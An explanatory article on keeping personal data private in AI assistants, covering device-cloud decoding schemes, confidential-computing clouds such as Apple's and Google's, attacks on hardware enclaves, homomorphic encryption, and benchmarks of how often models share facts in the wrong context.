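In 2023 Google reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees and that every future launch would need them. Two of the models also used secure aggregation. In February 2024 Google reported more than 30 models with user-level guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

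At the low end of that range, ε = 0.994, a 50% suspicion that someone participated can rise to at most 73%. At the high end, 13.69, the limit is above 99.999%, so the guarantee provides almost no formal protection, although clipping and noise may still defeat practical attacks. Someone who types in one language may have much stronger formal protection than someone who types in another. The figures date from 2024, and models launched since may have different values.

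### Conversational assistants

The published training policies for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cover conversations the companies already hold on their servers. They do not describe federated training.

Model size is one obstacle to changing this. Even a 3-billion-parameter model strained the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues used, and the leading assistants' models are far too large for a phone. A company could use federated training on a smaller model and run it on the device.

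Whatever Ines's phone did overnight, the provider could still read any question she sent to a cloud assistant.

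## Splitting the work between a device and a cloud model

Ines could keep her questions from the provider by running the whole assistant on her laptop, with retrieval from notes stored there. But the strongest models are too large for a laptop, and small models write noticeably worse. In *SpecSteer*, Lv, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared models of 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters with 32-billion-parameter models from the same families. They gave the small models retrieval, an adapter or both, and gave the large models no personal data. The large models still did better on 22 of 24 measures across six writing tasks. Small models can do well at classification, though. In one classification task, the smallest model with an adapter got 85% of the answers right, against 16% for the unpersonalised large model.

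Several designs keep the user's history on the device but use a cloud model for most of the writing. A model on the device and the cloud model produce one answer together, and the cloud model never receives the stored history.

### Adjusting the cloud model's predictions

*CoSteer* (2026) describes a form of context steering split between two models. A small local model predicts each token with and without the personal notes, and the device adds the difference to the cloud model's prediction:

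log p(t) = log p_cloud(t) + β[log p_with(t) − log p_without(t)] + constant

Here p_with and p_without are the local model's probabilities with and without the notes, β sets how strongly the notes affect the result, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The device multiplies each cloud probability by (p_with / p_without)^β and rescales the results.

Suppose Ines asks whether a job with night shifts would suit her, and the answer so far is "Night shifts can cause". With β = 1 and three candidates for the next token, the calculation is:

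| Candidate | Cloud model | Local, without notes | Local, with notes | Ratio | Cloud × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiredness | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 34% |
| seizures | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.600 | 59% |
| boredom | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.067 | 7% |

The notes make "seizures" six times as likely in the local model, which is enough to put it ahead of "tiredness". The device picks a token and sends it to the cloud, which predicts the next one.

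The full version of CoSteer repeats the adjustment 20 times per token, but each repetition only increases the multiplier on the same difference. With the published settings, one repetition is equivalent to β ≈ 0.48 and 20 to β ≈ 1.78. In the example, "seizures" would have a probability of 27% after one repetition and 91% after 20. The device could get the same result by adjusting once with β ≈ 1.78, which would save most of the roughly 25 milliseconds per token that the repetitions take.

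### The cloud drafts and the device revises

CoSteer needs an exchange with the cloud for every token. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, reduce the number of exchanges with a system called P3. The cloud model drafts ten tokens from the request alone. The device retrieves relevant items from the user's history, and a small local model uses them to check the draft. It accepts a token t if

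p_with(t) / p_with(t*) ≥ 0.05

where t* is the token that the local model considers most likely. At the first token that fails, the device substitutes t*, discards the rest of the draft and asks the cloud to continue from there.

In the example, "tiredness" would pass, because 0.30/0.60 is 0.5. P3 changes a draft only when it clashes strongly with the notes. If the cloud model wrote that night work was "fine" for Ines, and the local model gave "fine" a probability of 0.01 and "risky" 0.50, the ratio would be 0.02 and the device would write "risky" instead.

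Before the revised text goes back, a filter masks identifiers that also appear in the retrieved items, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. The design also lets users list their own keywords to mask. Ines could add "seizures", but the cloud model would then have to continue a sentence with its most important word missing.

The paper is inconsistent about the threshold. Under its algorithm, a threshold of zero accepts every draft token, but the discussion of the results treats zero as using only the device's tokens. This makes the reported effects of other thresholds hard to interpret.

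### The device drafts and the cloud checks

SpecSteer, from several of the researchers behind CoSteer, reverses these roles. It builds on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This saves time if the large model accepts most of them.

The usual check compares the probabilities that the large model and the drafting model assign to a token. If Ines's device drafted "seizures" using her notes, the cloud would accept it with a probability of 0.10/0.60, or 17%, so the check would tend to reject the tokens that make the answer personal.

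Lv and colleagues instead compare the large model with a second copy of the small model, which runs in the cloud without the notes:

acceptance probability = min(1, p_cloud(t) / (λ · p_without(t)))

With the default λ of 0.5, the ratio for "seizures" is 0.10/(0.5 × 0.10) = 2, so the cloud always accepts it. The rule follows from CoSteer's formula at β = 1, where the target is proportional to p_cloud × p_with / p_without. Speculative decoding divides this target by the device's probability of drafting the token, which is p_with, so the only term that depends on the notes cancels out. λ replaces the scaling constant.

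The check can still catch the small model's mistakes. If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.40 without notes and the large model gives it 0.02, the cloud accepts the token 10% of the time. After a rejection, the cloud sends scores for 32 candidates. The device adds the personal part of the calculation and picks a replacement.

### What crosses the network

| Design | Device to cloud | Cloud to device |
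|---|---|---|
| CoSteer | The request, then each chosen token | Scores for the whole vocabulary, for every token |
| P3 | The request, then the accepted tokens and any replacement, with recognised identifiers masked | Ten draft tokens per round |
| SpecSteer | The request, all draft tokens, and any replacement | Acceptance or rejection, with 32 candidate scores after a rejection |

CoSteer needs to transfer by far the most data. The Qwen2.5 models used in some of its tests have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, so sending a 16-bit score for each one would take about 300 KB per generated token, or 76 MB for a 250-token answer.

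SpecSteer sends much less data but may reveal more. The device writes its drafts directly from the user's history and uploads them before the cloud decides whether to accept them. If a draft included a name from one of Ines's letters, the provider would receive that name even if the cloud rejected it and it never appeared in the answer.

### Quality and delay

The CoSteer and SpecSteer results below both use Qwen3-32B in the cloud and Qwen3-0.6B on the device. Their scores are ROUGE-1, out of 100. For P3, another language model scored how well the answers covered what each person wanted to know, also out of 100.

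| Test | Local model with history | Cloud model without history | Both together | Cloud model with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSteer, paper abstracts | 42.48 | 41.05 | 43.74 | 44.46 |
| CoSteer, product reviews | 25.04 | 30.23 | 30.89 | 35.12 |
| CoSteer, Reddit posts | 26.17 | 29.01 | 26.75 | 32.63 |
| SpecSteer, paper abstracts | 39.89 | 40.18 | 41.35 | not reported |
| SpecSteer, product reviews | 23.18 | 31.18 | 33.03 | not reported |
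| SpecSteer, Reddit posts | 25.50 | 29.46 | 30.79 | not reported |
| P3, Qwen 2.5 (14B and 3B) | 39.52 | 42.41 | 46.24 | 49.23 |
| P3, Gemma 3 (12B and 4B) | 53.45 | 54.61 | 58.67 | 63.96 |

Combining the models usually worked better than using either alone, but CoSteer produced worse Reddit posts than the unpersonalised cloud model. SpecSteer did too with a pair of Llama models, scoring 24.29 against the cloud model's 27.84.

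Salemi and Zamani report that P3 achieves 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality of a cloud model with access to the user's history. But the same cloud model already achieves about 86% without any history. P3 closes 56% of the remaining gap with Qwen and 43% with Gemma, so it provides roughly half the benefit of sharing the history.

The designs differ more in speed. CoSteer produced 9.4 tokens per second, compared with 23.9 for ordinary generation. A variant that stops steering once the cloud model becomes confident reached 20.7, but in tests with a different pair of models it scored slightly below the unpersonalised cloud model on reviews. P3 averaged 23.6 seconds for an answer of about 253 tokens. The local model took 4.9 of those seconds, but it ran on a data-centre GPU and would probably be slower on Ines's laptop.

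With λ = 0.5, as in the table, SpecSteer was 1.74 times as fast as the cloud model alone. The headline speedup of 2.36 times comes from λ = 0.1, where SpecSteer accepts more of the device's drafts and quality drops slightly.

All the cloud models in these tests had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The leading assistants are much more capable, so a small local model might help them less, or override decisions that were better than its own.

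### What the cloud can still learn

Ines's request alone may reveal a lot about her. Salemi and Zamani asked a GPT model to infer a personal attribute, such as occupation or religion, from five options. Given only the question, the model was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Rewording the questions made little difference.

Adding P3's answer raised the figure to 58.5%. In another test, the attacker had to match each question to one of five similar user histories. It succeeded in 22.5% of cases with the question alone and 24% with the answer as well. Each test used 200 examples, so the increases were seven and three cases, too few to measure the extra leakage precisely. When the researchers chose the other four histories at random, the attacker identified the right person from the question alone almost every time.

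These tests also gave the attacker only the question and the final answer, not the cloud model's drafts. A real provider has those drafts and could compare them with the revisions to see exactly where the device changed them. With CoSteer, it could check the probability its own model had assigned to each token the device sent back.

In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (August 2026), Zhang, Zou and colleagues tested an attack that uses this kind of information. A 72-billion-parameter cloud model received a medical question, while a small local model received both the question and a private description of the patient. As in CoSteer, the device combined the two models' predictions and returned only the chosen tokens.

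The researchers collected the cloud model's 100 most likely tokens at every step. These lists included 43.0% of the tokens in the private details needed to answer the question. The cloud model then used the lists to reconstruct the description and recovered 39.2% of its words. When the device also uploaded its probabilities, the figures rose to 56.6% and 41.1%.

These percentages probably overstate what the collaboration reveals. A long answer produces thousands of candidate tokens, and a medical question would bring up many medical terms even if the device sent nothing. The researchers report no attack using the question alone, so it is unclear how much the returned tokens added. But these questions depended on the private text, so their answers may reveal more than P3's did.

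The researchers' defence, CoVeil, avoids tokens that the private text makes much more likely. When the device returned only tokens, CoVeil reduced exposure from 43.0% to 40.4% and accuracy from 59.3% to 56.3%. Reducing exposure to 25.6% cut accuracy to 20.2%, worse than guessing among the four options. When the device uploaded probabilities, CoVeil reduced exposure through those probabilities by up to 87.2%, but this figure doesn't count exposure through the finished answer, which the cloud also sees.

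Small clues can add up over many requests. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 1% chance that Ines has epilepsy. In the CoSteer example, her device chooses "seizures" 59% of the time, while a device without her notes would follow the cloud model and choose it 10% of the time. If the provider sees the word once, the odds are multiplied by 5.9 and the probability rises to about 5.6%. Three independent clues of the same strength would raise it to about 67%. None of the tests followed one person over a series of requests.

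Ines would still need to turn off training, because storing her history on the device does not keep her new requests out of the shared weights.

### Why closed models are hard to use

CoSteer needs the cloud model's score for every possible token. According to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite, these scores can leak proprietary information about the model, so companies that sell access to closed models have a reason to withhold them. SpecSteer needs fewer scores, but the provider has to run the check and host a copy of the small model.

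P3 should be easier to use because it needs only text from the cloud, but the cloud model must be able to continue an unfinished answer after the device has edited it. Salemi and Zamani tested only open models because they found that the interfaces for GPT and Gemini did not support this. Those interfaces required a new user message for each continuation, which made the answers inconsistent.

### Routing whole tasks

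A simpler approach gives each part of a task to one model or the other. On September 1, 2026, the AI search company Perplexity launched a version of this for Macs. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that a cloud model plans the task and does web research and difficult reasoning, while a local model handles steps that involve private files. In one demonstration, the local model updated a legal brief using confidential files while the cloud model searched public case law. Perplexity said only anonymised legal questions left the computer.

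A classifier called the Privacy Gate runs on the Mac and checks prompts, memory, logs and tool results before anything goes to the cloud, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). It looks for names, addresses, account numbers and other sensitive information. When it finds any, the user decides whether to process that part locally or share it.

Only ordinary text has to reach the cloud, so routing can work with closed models. But the local model has to be fairly capable, because it does the private steps by itself. 9to5Mac lists 24 GB as the minimum memory and recommends 32 GB.

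If the gate flags harmless text, Ines may get a weaker answer from the local model or have to approve the upload herself. She may also start approving uploads without checking them if warnings are frequent. If the gate misses something sensitive, the provider receives it and she cannot take it back. Even a gate that caught 99% of sensitive passages would miss ten in every thousand.

Health information is particularly easy to miss. "Could I work nights if lack of sleep brings on my attacks?" contains no name, address or number, but it strongly suggests an illness. *PAAC* (2026), which presents another system for dividing work between a device and the cloud, points out that whether information is sensitive depends on the user, task and context. It also warns that a local model that paraphrases the whole request can remove details the cloud model needs to use tools correctly.

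Perplexity lets users review which files the gate is set to keep local, in case it has missed one (Engadget, *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*). Company administrators can set one policy for everyone and inspect a record of what left each device, but they can only use the record to find a mistake after the data has left.

Nuñez also asked how Perplexity uses customer data for training. A spokesperson said the company was "not using it for post training", the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, and promised more details about non-enterprise accounts.

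Routing works best when the difficult part of a task doesn't require private data. The cloud model could research how night work affects sleep, and the local model could relate the findings to Ines's epilepsy. But if she wants the strongest model to consider her seizure history, medication and shift pattern together, she has to send it all three.

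## Hardware-isolated clouds: processing data the operator cannot read

If Ines sends her seizure history, medication and shift pattern to an ordinary cloud model, the provider can read all of it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism. The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, so the operating system and other software outside the area can access only encrypted data.

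The model inside the secure hardware processes unencrypted text, so isolation does not make its answers worse. Ines could get the answer quality of a large model with access to her whole history, which the device-cloud splits only partly achieved.

### One request from start to finish

Before sending anything, her phone asks for attestation, to check that the server really has such an area and is running the right software. Designs differ in the details, but a typical request has five steps:

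1. The phone sends the server a new random number and asks for an attestation report.
2. The server's processor computes a hash of the software in the isolated area. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The processor puts the hash, the phone's random number, its own firmware version and a public key created inside the area into a report, and signs it with a secret key that the chipmaker has certified.
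3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log of approved software. It also checks for its random number, which proves that the report isn't an old one. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the matching private key, which stays inside the isolated area, can unlock it.
5. Software in the area decrypts the request and the model writes an answer. The server encrypts the answer, sends it to the phone and discards both texts.

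The log is necessary because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. Outside researchers can examine the programs in the log. If the provider wrote a special version that copied Ines's requests, it would have to add that version to the log, where others could find it. Otherwise, her phone would refuse to connect.

*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app from the small company sol pbc. The app checks signed evidence from an AMD processor, the software that started the machine and an Nvidia GPU against values built into its open-source code. The company therefore can't change what the app accepts without visibly shipping a new release to everyone.

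### Who Ines still has to trust

The user has to trust the company that designs the chip, because the chip processes her text unencrypted. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues point out in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025) that a chip's designers could always add a hidden way to copy data out of it.

She also has to trust her phone's software to make the checks properly, and to trust the company that approves the server's software. The public log helps only if competent people examine it. Someone also has to guard the machines, because physical access allows attacks that can't be made over the network.

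Isolation also ends when the answer leaves the server, so it does not protect her from people who receive the assistant's emails.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the models on its devices. At first it ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements that the system has to meet:

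- **Stateless computation:** PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the protections are technical and do not rest on a policy that staff could break.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers have no special tools for looking at user data while the system is running, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot pick out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
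- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running the same version.

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (Dawson, 2026, *Apple and NVIDIA Partner on Apple's Third Generation of Private Cloud Compute*). The new machines are in Google's data centres and handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use. They run models that Apple developed with technology from Google's Gemini. Intel processors provide one isolated area through a feature called TDX, the Nvidia GPUs provide their own, and Google's Titan security chip helps verify the machine. According to Google Cloud, the two companies jointly developed the underlying software and made it open source.

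Google operates these machines, but Apple decides which software they may run, and Apple's devices refuse anything Apple has not approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent hardware vendors.

Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer preview. Requests early in the preview may therefore have had weaker protection on Google's machines than on Apple's.

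### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own system in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promised that "not even Google" could access the sensitive data the system processes. Its first uses included Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of recordings in more languages.

A request passes through several servers that run in isolated areas on AMD processors, then reaches a Gemini model on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The TPUs did not have a standard TEE, but Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes them as a hardened platform with comparable protection, on which administrators cannot run commands of their own. Google has since presented the 8tx, a TPU for confidential AI that it pairs with AMD processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

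Before the launch, Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it but did not examine the AMD isolation or the phone apps. Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings from the review, three of medium risk and the rest lower.

In the reviewed version, the phone's software contained a public key, and a Google service called Keystore held the matching private key. Keystore would decrypt a request only for a server with a valid authorisation token, which another Google service, Borg Prime, issued after checking the server's attestation. The phone did not compare the server's software with a public log.

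This protects Ines well against one dishonest employee, because separate procedures guard Keystore and Borg Prime. It protects her less well against Google itself, which could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that copies her requests. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system limits the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

They consider this power unavoidable because Google makes the TPUs. That is true of a hidden channel in the hardware, but not of the false token. If phones accepted only software listed in a public log, Google would have to publish the modified program or find another way in.

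Google published hashes of its server programs in 2025, but only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether the running software was genuine. Even the auditors sometimes had to trust Google. For example, to confirm that a crashing program left no copy of its memory behind, they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed it.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. In *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Phones will be able to check the software before they send personal data.

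### Hiding who sent a request

In case someone breaks the isolation, Private AI Compute also sends requests through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly to hide the phone's IP address from Google. The two companies can see where a request came from but cannot decrypt it.

Google still has to know that each request comes from a genuine phone that isn't overusing the service. The phone therefore gets a token in advance, signed with a blind signature. The server signs the token without seeing it, so it can't recognise the token later.

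A toy example with small numbers shows how this works. All results are remainders after division by 33. The server's public exponent is 3 and its secret exponent is 7.

1. The phone's token is 5. It picks the random number 2 and sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The server signs 7 by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, the signature for 5.

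Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The signing server has handled only 7 and 28, and cannot link them to 5 and 14. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

The weakness that Anderson and colleagues found is in the timing. A phone has to complete several steps shortly before its request arrives, and each step narrows down when the request could have been sent. If 200 phones completed them in the right few seconds, any of those phones could have sent the request, but if only Ines's phone did, Google could tell that the request was hers.

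Unusual habits, such as often uploading long documents or always sending two requests together, make the match easier because they produce a recognisable pattern. The system also did not pad messages to a standard length, so an observer could estimate the length of a request and its answer.

NCC Group rated the timing attack's exploitability as low and its overall risk as medium. Google replied that the risk was theoretical, because traffic from many users makes it difficult to match requests to people. Anderson and colleagues accept that the traffic helps, but still call timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system. A single insider could in principle try the attack, and it would be hard to detect. Google's argument is weakest for people with unusual habits and when few others are using the service.

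An attacker who makes a successful match learns who sent a request, but not what it contained. To read the request, the attacker would also have to break the isolation. Google could also identify users by cooperating with Cloudflare or Fastly, which Anderson and colleagues think would most likely happen through a court order.

### Adding memory to a stateless system

Apple requires PCC to delete the data from each request after responding, and Private AI Compute originally worked the same way. This protects Ines because someone who breaks into a server today will not find last month's letters there, but an assistant that keeps nothing from past requests cannot adapt to her.

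One solution is to keep her user state on the phone and send only the relevant part with each request, such as a few retrieved notes. If the service accepted other kinds of user state, an 8 KB style vector would upload almost instantly, while an 8.39 MB adapter would take more than three seconds at 20 megabits per second. The sol pbc journal works broadly like this, sending one piece of work to the cloud and leaving the rest of the journal on the device.

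This is awkward when Ines switches to her laptop, which may not have the same history. Google also argues that the usual workarounds, such as lists of facts and preferences, do not give an assistant enough context to help continuously.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a different solution, in which each user would have an encrypted store in the cloud and only the user's devices would hold the keys. As Pogorelec describes it, a request would open an encrypted channel between the device and an isolated area on the server. Software there would decrypt the stored information temporarily, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt the store again.

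As far as public reports show, Google had not shipped this memory by early December 2026. In September, it presented the memory's uses, such as starting a task on smart glasses and finishing it on a laptop, as possibilities rather than current features.

If the design works as described, Google would store Ines's history without being able to read it, and a thief who copied it would get only encrypted data. Deletion would also be easier, because once every copy of her key is gone, the data is unreadable everywhere, including in old backups.

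However, memory would make a successful attack on the isolated area more damaging, because the attacker could get any of the user's history that the server had decrypted to answer the current request, as well as the request itself.

### What happens if Ines loses her phone

If the only key is on a user's phone and she loses the phone, she also loses the assistant's memory. She could keep a copy of the key on another device, but that doesn't help someone who owns only one device, or whose phone and laptop are stolen together. Google's announcement, as Pogorelec reports it, doesn't explain how recovery would work.

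WhatsApp dealt with a similar problem in its encrypted backups by keeping recovery keys in a vault of hardware security modules, according to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*. These modules are tamper-resistant devices that store secrets separately from the rest of the service.

A vault of this kind can limit the number of guesses. Suppose Ines protects her key with a random six-digit PIN, which has a million possible values. A thief who could test guesses on their own computer would find the PIN almost at once. If the vault locks after ten wrong attempts, the thief's chance of success is 1 in 100,000. But Ines has to trust whoever built the vault, and the key is no longer held only on her devices.

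Ines could instead write down a long recovery code. Then nobody else would hold the key, but if she lost both the code and the phone, nobody could restore her memory.

A stolen phone is a separate danger, because a thief who can unlock it can ask the assistant about its owner. Malicious software on the phone might also look for the key or for personal data stored there. Ang and Jiang (2026) introduced Android's new on-device AI seal in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. The seal puts sensitive AI work in an isolated area of the phone, and Google designed it to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over the main operating system.

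### Attacks on the isolation

Researchers published several physical attacks on TEEs in autumn 2025. The most serious, TEE.fail, defeated the latest isolation features from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the attacker puts a small, cheap piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, and the attack then takes about three minutes. Two attacks from the month before, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

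TEE.fail exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and eventually work out secret keys.

On Intel machines those secrets include the attestation key, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains. Whoever has this key can read what the server is processing and still send Ines's phone a valid report that the server is secure. Her phone's checks would all pass, and it would then encrypt her seizure history in a way the attacker could decrypt.

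All three chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are supposed to withstand. This is reasonable if the danger comes from hackers on the network or other customers on the same machine. It is a problem for Ines, who wants protection from the provider, because the provider owns the building and controls the operating system. Google relies largely on guarded data centres to prevent physical attacks, which protects against outsiders but not against Google itself.

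Apple's precautions on Google Cloud would make a stolen Intel key less useful, because the attacker's machine would also have to be in Apple's hardware record and, for the most sensitive parts, pass a check that depends on a second vendor. If that vendor is Google, through its Titan chip, the check gives less protection against Google itself.

Other attacks need only control of the software that hosts the isolated area, not access to the hardware. The host cannot read the encrypted memory, but it may still learn something from when and how a program uses it. Leaks of this kind are called side-channel leaks. *SNPeek*, by Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, studies them in privacy applications that run on confidential virtual machines, and treats the service provider as a potential attacker. Apple says it does not rely on TEEs alone to stop side-channel attacks, and that its rules on transparency and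 staff access also cover the host software.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as damaging. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference, which uses AMD and Nvidia isolation to run AI features on encrypted messages. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Several allowed an attacker to get around attestation:

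- The server loaded some settings after the processor had computed the hash, so an attacker could add code without changing the fingerprint.
- The attestation left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious host could use them to connect a fake device and copy memory.
- The check trusted the firmware's own report of its version, so outdated firmware could pass as current.
- The phone did not send a new random number, so an attacker with stolen session keys could keep reusing an old report.

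Developers can fix mistakes like these in software. The sol pbc app, for example, requires fresh evidence and reads the firmware version from the chip's certificate. The physical attacks are harder to fix because they exploit the design of the memory encryption.

Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, supports the technology but concludes that its list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation infrastructure does not work at scale. A TEE still makes spying much harder for a provider than on an ordinary server, where an administrator can simply open a log. But a determined provider with access to its own machines may be able to get past the TEE.

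### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware with Ines's data. Her phone encrypts the data and keeps the key. The server computes on the encrypted data without decrypting it and returns an encrypted result, which only her phone can decrypt.

A simple scheme for single bits shows how this is possible. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the phone picks random whole numbers q and r and computes

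c = pq + 2r + m

To decrypt c, it divides by p and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0.

Suppose p = 101 and the phone encrypts 1 twice. With q = 7 and r = 3 it gets 714, and with q = 5 and r = 2 it gets 510. The server multiplies them without knowing p and returns 364,140. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1, matching 1 × 1 = 1. Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,224. Dividing that by 101 leaves 12, which is even, so the answer is 0. This is also correct, because 1 + 1 = 0 in single-bit arithmetic. In principle, these two operations are enough to build any computation.

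The difficulty is that the random part, or noise, grows with each multiplication. The two encrypted bits had remainders of 7 and 5, and their product had a remainder of 35. If the server multiplies by 510 again, the noise becomes 175. Because 175 is more than 101, dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 74, and the phone reads 0 instead of 1. Practical schemes use different mathematics, but their noise also grows, so they have to limit the number of steps or regularly reduce the noise with a slow extra computation.

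A language model with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, or 1.75 trillion for a 250-token answer. It also uses functions such as exponentials, which the server has to approximate with additions and multiplications.

*How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, August 2026) presents HEIR, an open-source compiler from Google. It converts an AI model trained in the normal way into a program that accepts encrypted input. Without such a tool, a company needs a team of cryptographers to do this efficiently. Google and its partners used HEIR for four demonstrations: recommending content, detecting credit card fraud, finding suspicious network traffic and recognising the spoken word that activates an assistant.

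None of these is a language model. Kun says the overhead of homomorphic encryption is falling quickly, and several companies are building special chips for it. But Anderson and colleagues judged in 2025 that the best methods were still "many orders of magnitude" too slow for AI inference. They found secure multi-party computation, which splits the work between several providers, impractical for the same reason. HEIR makes it easier to write programs that run on encrypted data, but a model that writes Ines's letters would still need trillions of slow encrypted operations for each answer.

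## What the assistant's answers and actions reveal

Even if a server could write Ines's letters without decrypting her data, other people would still read the letters. A personalised answer depends on the user state, so whoever receives it may learn something about the user, wherever the system keeps that state.

Suppose Ines asks her assistant to arrange next month's shifts with her manager. The assistant might obviously leak her epilepsy by mentioning it, but even a request for no late shifts could reveal something. Say the assistant makes that request 60% of the time for users whose notes mention epilepsy and 20% of the time for everyone else. The request is then three times as likely if she has epilepsy, so a manager who thought there was a 1% chance that she had it should now put the chance at about 3%. The assistant's messages would reveal nothing about her epilepsy only if her epilepsy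 had no effect on them, and then the assistant would not be adapting to it at all.

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal exposure, which is the private data a system uses while working, from external leakage, which is the part of that data an observer can recover from the system's output. For example, an assistant can retrieve ten notes into its prompt and then write an email that reveals one of them, or none.

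### When a disclosure is appropriate

Ines wants the assistant to disclose some information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing in line with the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

Ines's epilepsy belongs in a letter to her neurologist and in a message to the occupational health officer who decides whether she can work nights. Her complaint to the insurer doesn't belong in the message to the officer. A message to her manager about shifts should mention her epilepsy only if she chooses to disclose it. A fixed list of secrets can't capture this, because whether to include a fact depends on the message.

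A user's usual writing style can also be wrong for some messages. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models avoid applying stored preferences that do not suit a message to a third party. For example, short sentences without small talk work well in a complaint to an insurer but could seem cold in a condolence card to a colleague.

### How often models share the wrong facts

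*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for contextual integrity. It has ten fictional people with about 147 facts each, covering areas such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or reporting a life event to an employer's benefits office.

GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task, judging from three points of view that ranged from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it. The benchmark scores only the labels on which all three agreed. On average, about 7 facts were necessary for a task and 84 were inappropriate.

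The researchers put all of a person's facts in the prompt and asked the model for five versions of each message. Another model checked which facts the messages stated in full. The violation rate is the share of facts that appeared at least once in a message where they did not belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
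|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also supplied the labels. The violation rates count a fact as leaked if it leaks even once in the roughly 230 messages that each person's tasks produced, so a high rate does not mean that most messages contained a leak. If a fact independently has a probability p of leaking into each message, the probability that it leaks into at least one of n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 68% when p = 0.5% and n = 230.

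This is still a sensible way to count, because Ines might send hundreds of messages and just one is enough to reveal her epilepsy to her manager. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks with one message each. With five messages per task, it reached 25.1% because the model leaked different facts each time.

Models usually found the right subject but included too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. One message telling a benefits office about a divorce included the court's case number. Similarly, an assistant might rightly tell occupational health about Ines's epilepsy but also include her medication dose.

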